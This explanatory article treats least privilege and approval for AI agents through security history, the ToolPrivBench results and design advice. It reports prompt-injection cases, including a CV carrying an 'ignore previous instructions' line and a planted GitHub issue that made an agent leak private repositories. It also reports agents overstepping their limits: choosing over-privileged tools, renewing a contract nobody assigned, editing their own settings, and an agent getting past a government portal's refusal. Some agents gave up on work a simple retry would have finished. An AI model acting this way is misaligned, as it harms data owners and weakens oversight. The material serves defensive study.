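# Least privilege for AI agents: approving new data sources, wider tool scope and reads across memory partitions

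## What an agent can reach, and what least privilege means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools through software, so that its output can search a database, send a message or change a file. Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program should have the access its job needs and no more. The rule is about half a century older than AI agents, but agents make it harder to follow because their jobs often turn out to need more access than anyone foresaw. An agent may then try to use a data source it has not used before, a more powerful operation in a tool it already has, or records it stored while working for someone else. Most of the ideas involved are old, but official guidance is recent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, was a draft concept paper in February.

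### A model in a loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes an agent as a model that repeatedly calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the host, calls the model and runs the tools. Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support assistant that her parcel never arrived. The host sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message, and each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model answers with structured text that names a tool, such as the order lookup, and fills in her order number. The host runs the lookup, adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next output, and calls the model again. The model may then request a call to the courier's tracking service. The loop continues until the model produces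 a reply to the customer instead of another tool call.

The context lasts only as long as the session, so many agents also have a memory. The host saves some of the text, such as a summary of the conversation, and retrieves it in a later session, where it enters the context like any tool result. This can expose information to people who should not have it. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that an agent with memory can bring up sensitive data from earlier sessions unless something controls what it retrieves. To limit this risk, the agent's stored memory can be divided into memory partitions, each reserved for one user, session, tenant (a client organisation that shares the system with others), agent or group.

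Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool invocation in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* as any request from the model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something. Reading therefore counts as an action, and they hold that a low-risk lookup needs authorisation just as a payment does, although the consequences differ. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and report that a growing share of these tools act on the world.

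### Who may do what

A principal is a person, agent or service in whose name access is requested. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose glossary contains much of this vocabulary. In the shop, the customer, the company, the assistant and the payment service are all principals, and a single refund can involve all four.

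A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading one customer's orders. A grant is the set of permissions, with their conditions, that a principal delegates to an agent for a task. An approval is explicit confirmation, from someone entitled to give it, of a sensitive operation or a larger grant. Tool scope is the set of operations, resources and argument values that a tool makes available to an agent. A payment tool that can refund up to £20 has a smaller scope than one that can refund any sum. A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do.

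*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between the list of tools a host gives an agent, which shows what the agent can invoke, and authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to do. In the paper's example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records has tools to process them locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. Its permission to read the records does not include permission to disclose them to another company.

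An agent with a valid credential can also exceed what the user allowed. In another of Zhou and Zhang's cases, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system correctly records the recipient and the content in a policy, but then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail without restricting either. The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine, and would deliver the summary, or anything else, to Bob. Every component has followed its own rules, but none has enforced the user's limit. Security engineers would say that authentication succeeded (the service identified the caller) but authorisation failed (nobody allowed this caller to do this).

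*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can directly access, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. If Bob may not read a file but Alice may, and Alice sends him copies, then Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. For an agent, the useful term is effective authority, which means everything the agent can cause to happen, including through credentials that its tools hold. The shop's assistant may have no permission to access the payroll records, but if its reporting tool logs in to the company database with an administrator's password, those records are still within its effective authority.

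### Three principles from 1975

*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), lists eight design principles, three of which matter most here.

Least privilege, as defined in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can cause. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. The paper describes an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but cannot print the list of everyone who holds a reservation. The airline withholds the list so that a police request for it will reach the correct level of management, which makes management approval a condition of the wider read.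 The paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that human judgement has an opportunity to discourage abuse.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority can change after that check. If the shop's assistant looks up an order at nine and the company withdraws the assistant's access to that account at ten, a host that reuses the result of the nine o'clock check will still return the record at eleven.

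Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. The argument for them is that a mistake in a list of permitted operations usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden operations lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Suppose the shop adds a tool that exports the whole customer list and forgets to mention it in the assistant's policy. The assistant can use the tool if the policy lists forbidden tools, but not if it lists permitted ones.

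Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean either least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. For agents, least authority is the safer reading, because an agent with few permissions can still have broad access if one of its tools holds an administrator's password.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Many systems make it hard to give a program only the access it needs, because a program gets its access from the account it runs under. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up to it. On the Unix operating system, for example, a program that asks to open a file presents nothing to support the request, which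 succeeds if the user's account has the right to open that file.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands for copying a file, and the comparison shows how ambient authority gives a program more access than its task needs. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's authority over the file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files and passes only those to the program, which needs no other access to make the same copy. An assistant that runs under an employee's login is like `cp`, because each call carries all of the employee's permissions, whatever the task.

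Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story about how this goes wrong. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates source code) that kept statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the company's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

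Hardy had trouble identifying which code was at fault. The compiler could not reject every output file in its home directory, because some user might have a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive names would need revision whenever somebody added a file. He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Miller, Yee and Shapiro later defined a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from several sources, and a confused deputy as one manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. The engineers tried a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. A user could then direct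 output only to a file for which he already held a capability, so a user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

The support assistant is a deputy in just this sense. It takes its requests from customers and does its work with the company's credentials.

### What changes when the program is an agent

With conventional software, someone can decide on access after looking at the program. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, whose developer chooses permissions for a fixed purpose and whose code an analyst can read to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program to read. They imagine a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else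 in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. When the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, and by then the context may contain text from strangers. Clearing the context before working out the new policy is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned.

Even when the request is known, there may be no single least set of permissions, because different plans for the same task need different access. Zhou and Zhang return to the report that an agent could prepare locally or through a hosted service. The hosted plan might need every permission it includes, even though the agent could prepare the report without using that plan. In their notation, G is the set of permissions in the current grant and A(π) is the set that a plan π requires. Among the plans that do the job well enough, the agent should look for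 one with A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the grant already covers everything the plan needs. If there is none, the system can propose a larger grant, produce a reduced result or ask the user what was meant. Some starting grants will therefore be too small, however carefully someone drew them up.

The other difference is that text the agent reads can redirect it. When the agent wrongly treats some of that text as instructions, this is called prompt injection. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a CV whose hidden text tells a recruitment system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or they can mark for it which passages are data. But the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that all such measures add a distinction between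 instruction and data to a technology that inherently has none.

Stopping agents from taking direction from what they read wouldn't help either, because they need some outside instructions, such as tool descriptions. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may also find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how large a change it prompts. Zhou and Zhang draw the same boundary in terms of authority. An agent can use a trusted directory to find the address of Alice, whom the grant already names. But sending Bob a copy because of a request in a retrieved document would be a new disclosure, and a document can't authorise one.

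Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content can direct the use of the user's authority. The NCSC likewise uses the term "inherently confusable deputy". The agent's case is worse than that of Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so an engineer could in principle attach a different authority to each. A model takes in the shop's rules, the customer's message and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and all of them may influence its next tool call. Training the model to refuse does not remove the risk because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, a guard that is right 99 per cent of the time still leaves 1 per cent to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the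 risk and the impact instead of hoping for a complete fix. Least privilege limits the impact, since injected text cannot make the assistant leak a record that none of its tools will fetch.

### Three requests from a support assistant

Suppose the shop gives its assistant limited permissions. The assistant may read the help pages, the current customer's order history, and the memory partition that holds their earlier conversations. It also has a payments tool, but the tool's scope covers only checking whether a refund has gone through. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for the same kettle.

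The order history lists one kettle and no card charges, so the assistant asks to read the billing database, which would be a new data source. It finds two charges there and asks for permission to issue refunds, which would widen the scope of a tool it already has. The customer then mentions that her neighbour had the same problem last month and that the shop fixed it within a day. The assistant asks to read the neighbour's stored history to see what the shop did. This would be a cross-partition read, which means retrieving a memory record from a partition that the current task doesn't entitle the agent to read.

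Each request is for an access expansion, meaning any change that lets an agent reach data or perform operations outside its current grant. An agent that works out which of the customer's two recent orders she means is not expanding its access, because its grant covers both. Access can also expand without a request. Zhou and Zhang mention a tool that starts forwarding data to an external service while its name and arguments stay the same.

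The requests carry different risks. Access to billing would only let the assistant read, but other people's card details could then be in its context when it processes the customer's next message. A refund moves money. The neighbour's history concerns someone who is not in the conversation and has not consented. All three requests have an innocent explanation, but a customer who wanted an undeserved refund or a neighbour's records could write a message that led the assistant to make the same requests.

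Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that access control becomes much more complex once running programs can request changes to access. To determine whether a user named O'Hara could read file X, they wrote, one has to check whether he has access now, then whether he may change the rules for that file, then whether he may change who is allowed to change those rules. The assistant's reach likewise includes both the access it has now and any further access it can get by asking. How much it can get depends on who, or what, answers its requests.

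## Why wider access should need approval, and the case against it

If the support assistant could approve its own requests, its initial permissions would not restrict it. It could open the billing database, issue refunds and read the neighbour's history whenever it judged that the task required this. The case for having someone else decide depends on how often agents misjudge what a task requires and how much harm could result.

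### How far a mistake can go

An agent can do no more harm than its effective authority allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An approval step lowers this maximum by requiring such a decision before the damaging action. If the assistant has to ask before issuing refunds, a wrong conclusion about the kettle leads only to a request, which someone can turn down.

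Agents often have far more access than their current task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in collections called repositories. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can open. To summarise one repository's open issues (bug reports and requests), it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would fit that job, but the more closely access is fitted to one task, the sooner the agent has to ask for more. Its next job might be to repair a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after might concern a different repository.

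Having a valid credential doesn't settle whether an agent should get wider access. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep the invoices from being held up. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody gave the agent the job of doing. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because none of its rules covered the case. The agent may instead pay for the renewal because it infers that doing so helps with the invoices.

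### What a read leaves behind

Reading carries a risk even though, unlike making a payment, it leaves the database unchanged, because the agent now has the data. If the shop withdraws the assistant's access to billing after ten minutes, the rows the assistant has already read stay in its context and can turn up in anything it writes for the rest of the session. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the system to treat a source's sensitivity as "sticky". A session that has held private data would count as holding it until the host discards the context, even if the access has expired.

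Someone has to approve access to sensitive data before the agent reads it, because a leaked card number can't be recovered the way a mistaken refund sometimes can. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each message before it goes out. That approval can stop a bad message, but it comes after the agent has read the sensitive record, and it doesn't block any other route by which the contents might leave.

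### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

Much of the danger comes from the combination of an agent's abilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no way to direct the agent, no private data to take, or no way to get the data out.

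Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Users who combine tools from different makers don't get this protection, because each tool may be harmless until another adds the missing capability that an attack needs.

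Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the combination with a single tool connection. Invariant, which sells security software for agents, set up the test on a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. Acting as the account's owner, they then asked an assistant running Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could see it. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and a salary.

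This was a demonstration by a company with a product to sell, and it does not show how often such attacks happen. But the attack worked without any broken software, and the agent opened only repositories its credential allowed it to open. The assistant asked by default for confirmation of each tool call, although Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that restricts an agent to one repository per session. With access limited this way, the agent's first attempt to read a private repository would have been an access expansion, and the owner would have received a request unrelated to the issues he had asked about.

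GitHub (2025) later introduced a scan for credentials in agents' tool calls on public repositories. The scan blocks a common way of stealing passwords and tokens, but it would probably have missed this leak because a salary does not look like a credential.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. The third property includes deleting files as well as sending them, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

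Meta offers several ways for an email assistant to comply with the rule. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no real inbox. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change its configuration during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outward channel before it opens any internal system. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, since an agent with only two of the properties can still make mistakes or have more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues are stricter about the full combination and would set a ceiling that blocks it whatever the agent's reasons.

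The rule shows why the shop should be careful about the assistant's request to read the billing database. The assistant already has untrusted input and an outward channel, because customers can write anything to it and receive its replies. While it can see only the current customer's orders, the worst it can send her is her own data. Access to everyone's billing records, even read-only, would complete the combination by adding other customers' private data.

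### How agents choose between weaker and stronger tools

Agents would not need outside approval for wider access if they reliably used the least powerful means available and asked for more only when they had to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. It looks for over-privileged tool selection, which means choosing a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do the task. For example, an agent answering a question about someone's calendar might open the whole workspace, including emails and files, when it also has a tool that reads only the calendar.

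The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 scenarios in eight fields, from healthcare to computer infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needs. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege tool. To check this, the researchers kept a tool only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 both judged it sufficient, and two human annotators then reviewed the remaining scenarios.

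The researchers also made calls to the weaker tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with privilege. The agent had five turns to retry the same tool, try another weaker one, move to a stronger one or stop. A scenario counted against the agent if it used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, at 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

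The scenarios fall into five categories according to what is excessive about the stronger tools. In the "data over-exposure" category these tools retrieve or reveal more data than the task needs. In "scope expansion" they affect several users, resources or systems when the task concerns only one. These two categories have 99 scenarios each, and Yang and colleagues found these rates of excess privilege in them:

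| Model | Data over-exposure (%) | Scope expansion (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 28.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.4 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.3 | 13.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24.2 | 17.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| GLM-5 | 14.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.0 | 1.0 |

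Nine of the eleven models chose tools that exposed excess data more often than tools that acted too widely. GLM-5 did well overall, but it chose a tool that exposed excess data in about one scenario in seven, its highest rate in any category. Most models chose tools that used administrator rights or skipped safety checks even more often. Qwen3-8B did so in over 80 per cent of the relevant scenarios.

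Failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios. It used one in 13 more after trying one weaker tool, and in another 35 after trying two. An agent is also likely to ask for wider access just after a failure. If the shop's order lookup times out, the assistant may conclude that it needs the billing database when it only needs to retry the lookup.

The benchmark does not directly test requests for access. The agent already had all six tools, so the results show how agents choose among tools they have been granted. It is reasonable to infer that an agent that overreaches with those tools will also ask for more access than it needs, but the benchmark does not establish this. The tools were also simulated, and real tasks seldom offer six interchangeable ways to do the same thing.

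### Labels, instructions and training

Agents might choose tools better if shown how powerful each one is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios in October 2026. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's line manager. The weaker tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and audit log. One of the stronger tools bypasses the checks and log by writing directly to the employee database. Each weaker tool fails on the first call and succeeds on the second.

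Every model worked under five conditions. The first was a baseline with the benchmark's ordinary prompt. The second added an instruction to prefer least privilege, the third added a note on each tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, and the fourth added both. The fifth added notes that gave only a typical response time, as a control to show whether any additional text would change the agent's choices.

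The privilege notes reduced premature use of stronger tools on seven of the eight models. The largest fall was on Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 1.5 per cent and hardly changed. Response times did not help any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised the rate by 12.1 percentage points.

Much of the improvement, however, came from agents merely delaying their use of stronger tools. The benchmark stops counting a switch to a stronger tool as premature once the agent has tried all three weaker ones, even though retrying any of them would have worked. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. At baseline, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With the privilege notes, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then used the same stronger tool. It retried the first tool and finished the job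 only when it also had the instruction. Across all scenarios, the notes cut the model's premature escalations by 19.3 points, while its delayed ones rose by 15.1.

The instruction and the notes worked best together on most models. The share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B completed without any stronger tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent, the largest gain in the study. But on five of the eight models, no condition brought the share above a third.

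Some of the original scores also look too favourable once delayed escalation is counted. Kimi K2.5 escalated prematurely in 18.0 per cent of baseline scenarios, but it used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3 per cent. Some of this escalation is defensible, since a person whose three usual tools had all failed might also want a stronger one, though in most workplaces they would have to ask for it.

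Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop instead. It typically tried each weaker tool once, got three errors and reported the failure, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. It completed only 19.9 per cent of baseline scenarios. Retrying would have been enough in this benchmark, but when the weaker tools cannot do the job, an approval step lets an agent like this request a stronger one instead of giving up.

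Any single rate should be read with some caution, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9 per cent in the original study and 12.9 per cent in the follow-up's baseline. The five larger models that Parkinson and colleagues tested, however, came out in the same order in both studies. The notes lowered Llama's rate to 3.9 per cent, but its completion rate also fell, from 82.0 to 45.2 per cent, partly because it often called tools that did not exist. The labels also have to come from a source that an attacker cannot edit. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the costs with random numbers, two Qwen models still showed most of the effect, which suggests that a model will also follow a false label.

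Training can change an agent's preferences more deeply. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned three small Qwen models on worked examples that compared the tools' privileges and distinguished temporary errors from a real lack of capability. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models most for finishing with weaker tools and penalised them most for choosing a stronger tool without trying a weaker one. Qwen3-8B improved greatly, but it still took more privilege than it needed in 27.0 per cent of scenarios, down from 64.9 per cent. The other two models ended at 39.7 and 18.9 per cent, and all three kept at least 95 per cent of their scores on tests of general ability.

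General safety training did not have the same effect. It can teach an agent to refuse harmful requests without teaching it to use narrow tools for legitimate ones. AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful tasks, reduced one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's rate of excess privilege rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

### Keeping the decision outside the agent

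Instructions, labels and training make an agent less likely to choose badly. They protect less once injected text has taken over the agent's plan, because the agent will then report that it needs whatever access the attacker wants. The decision to widen access therefore has to rest with someone the injected text cannot redirect.

An agent's permissions have to be stored where the agent can't change them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own settings file. Injected text could lead Amp to add commands to the list it ran automatically, and an attacker could then run code on the developer's machine. They recommend preventing the agent from editing such files and requiring human approval for any change to them.

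OpenAI's guide likewise recommends a new grant or a stronger approval for sensitive actions, so that an agent's access does not expand unnoticed. The owner can write a rule in advance instead of answering every request. This also keeps the decision outside the agent, as long as the agent cannot change the rule or the facts the rule depends on.

### Objections

Approval still matters when an employee's assistant can read only what the employee can read, though asking for it can seem a formality. The GitHub demonstration is the clearest example. The owner was entitled to read every repository the agent opened, but that did not mean he wanted the files published or that the agent needed them to summarise a list of issues.

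Michael Scott, head of security at the software vendor Immuta, gives further reasons in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He would trust agents less than the people they work for, because agents use access in ways nobody expected when granting it. An agent may also serve several employees with different permissions, or pass part of its work to another agent. And a security team may not know whether a dataset is suitable for a particular purpose, so that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the data. The objection to requiring approval is stronger for a private assistant that reads its user's files, takes in no outside text and shows the results only to that user, because an approval step would mainly interrupt users to ask about their own data.

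A subtler objection is that data can leak, but guarding the outward channels would be enough to prevent it, so reads could stay free. This would spare users many interruptions, but it is hard to find all the channels because some don't look like ways to send a message. In one case that Christodorescu and colleagues report, Microsoft's Copilot hid private data in an ordinary-looking link, which sent it to the attacker when the user clicked. In another, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers had overlooked a simple one for testing network connections. ChatGPT's Mac app leaked whole conversations through the address of an invisible image.

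This objection is partly right. Under Meta's rule, an agent can read private data without supervision if it receives no untrusted input or cannot act or communicate externally. The shop's assistant does not need to ask before opening a help page or the current customer's orders, because its grant already covers them. A read needs a decision when it brings in a new sensitive source or someone else's records, especially if the session already contains text from strangers.

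There is still reason to require approval for better models, even if they choose well without supervision. The benchmark gives some support to the view that they will: the small open-weight models did worst, Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always avoided excess privilege, and newer models may do better still. But good habits with tools are little protection against injected text, and Claude 4 Opus leaked the private repositories despite its safety training. A model can also be competent without knowing what its owner has authorised. For example, the invoice agent could understand the subscription perfectly and still have no right to sign the contract.

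A refusal does not always stop an agent either. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines met a refusal from an Australian government statistics portal and then got around its blocks. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The Australian government called the impact relatively minor. An approval step would not have been enough here, because the agent got in after being refused. Whoever refuses a request also needs a control that enforces the refusal.

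The most practical objection is that approval costs more than it saves. Each request interrupts someone and delays the task, and if people agree to nearly everything, the shop bears that cost for little protection. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *d* the chance that the approver catches a harmful one, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of a decision, including delays and mistaken refusals. Approval is worth having when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a decision costs the shop £1, a wrongful disclosure would cost it £10,000, and the approver catches half of the harmful requests. Approval is then worth having if more than one request in 5,000 is harmful. If tired approvers catch only 1% of harmful requests, the threshold rises to one request in 100.

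The objection is therefore strongest where requests are frequent and the stakes are low. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. We can't calculate *d* from that figure alone, because most of the requests may have deserved approval, but it gives little reason to think that people examine each one closely. Christodorescu and colleagues advise against asking users to confirm every page a browser agent visits, since users may lack both the expertise and the patience to judge. Meta also acknowledges that human approval is poorly suited to background work. Vendors have begun to reduce the number of prompts. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans, so that Claude Code asks its user less often.

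These difficulties are greatest when every action needs approval. An agent that asks only when it needs to go beyond its grant will ask less often, and its requests are more likely to deserve attention. Parkinson and colleagues would limit how much extra access an agent can hold and for how long, but they point out that a disclosure can happen in seconds. So where misuse can't be reversed, they would either forbid the access or require approval for each use. The shop can avoid many requests by letting its assistant see the current customer's card charges from the start. That would leave it to decide only on less routine requests, such as a large refund or a look at the neighbour's history.

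## Setting the access an agent starts with

Before the shop decides what access its assistant should start with, it has to find out what the assistant can already reach, which is often more than anyone intended. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. They also cite a count of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 per cent of which had more privilege than they needed. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give agents similarly broad access, with a fixed set of credentials at the start that covers every tool the agent's role might need.

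### Tools, data and the credentials behind them

For each of the assistant's tools, the shop needs to record the available operations, the data they touch, the credential the tool uses, and everything that credential would allow, because a list of tools alone would miss much of what the assistant can actually do. For example, the order lookup might use an account that can read only the orders table, while the reporting tool logs in with an administrator's password. The list should also include the assistant's stored memory, because it is another source of customer data.

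OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, traces "excessive agency" to three causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the job doesn't require, as when an order tool can also export the whole customer list. The shop should remove that function or find a narrower tool. Excessive permissions means that a tool does the right job but uses too powerful a credential, as the reporting tool does. It needs a new credential with less access. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can complete a serious action, such as a £500 refund, without anyone checking it. Fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place. If the shop hides the export function from the model, for example, the administrator's password still gives too much access.

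It is not clear how many developers do this. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, 8 described limiting which tools an agent could reach or how it could use them, and 9 described controlling its access to data and tools. The counts may be low, since some developers may have such controls but not have mentioned them.

### The agent's identity or its user's

Each credential on the list belongs either to the agent or to a person it works for. An assistant can act under the identity of the employee using it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" tokens, which pass on a user's authority without exceeding it. With such a token, a junior clerk cannot use the assistant to read salaries that he could not read himself. But the token only limits the assistant to the user's own access, which may be very broad. If the finance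 director asks the assistant to book a meeting room, it has her access to the company's accounts while it does so.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft recommends this, along with a named human owner and a written statement of what the agent is for. The company can then distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs, and can disable the agent without locking her out. The confused deputy is again a danger, because if the agent's identity can read salaries, the clerk may be able to get them by asking the agent. Microsoft also warns that teams often fail to settle whether an agent acts as itself, as its user or as some mix of the two. After an incident, their logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

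Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, combines the two. The credential records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task. When a task starts, the system takes a template of the permissions that kind of task needs and keeps only those that both the user and the agent service already have. The owner of the data can restrict these permissions further.

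Suppose the template for handling a complaint covers orders and card charges. A trainee who is allowed to see only orders gets an agent that can read only orders. The finance director gets an agent that can read both but not the accounts, because the template doesn't cover them. When a customer uses the assistant directly, *U* covers only her own records, even though the credential belongs to the shop.

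### Writing the baseline

An agent's baseline is the access it holds before it asks for anything. Parkinson and colleagues place the baseline inside an envelope, which is the most access the agent can obtain unless its owner changes the policy. The shop's baseline might cover the help pages and the current customer's orders and card charges. Small refunds would then be outside the baseline but inside the envelope, and payroll would be outside both.

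Microsoft advises basing an agent's permissions on small units of work, such as creating a draft support ticket, instead of on a department's needs, and separating roles that read from roles that write. Otherwise the agent's starting access tends to grow. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

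The coding assistant with the broad GitHub token, which had about 40 tools when summarising one repository's issues took only two, shows how much a careful baseline can remove. If the user has 50 repositories, the possible combinations of tool and repository are as follows:

| What the token allows | Tools | Repositories | Combinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every tool on every repository | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
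| Two read-only tools on every repository | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Every tool on one repository | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Two read-only tools on one repository | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The broad token gives the assistant a thousand times as many combinations as the task needs, and 800 of them can change something, because 16 of the tools can write to any of the 50 repositories. Narrowing only the tools or only the repositories removes most of the excess but leaves different risks. With two read-only tools on all 50 repositories, a planted issue could still lead the assistant to read private ones, although the assistant would need another channel to publish what it found. With every tool on one public repository, the assistant couldn't read private repositories but might change the code. The count is only a rough measure, because it gives reading an issue the same weight as deleting a repository.

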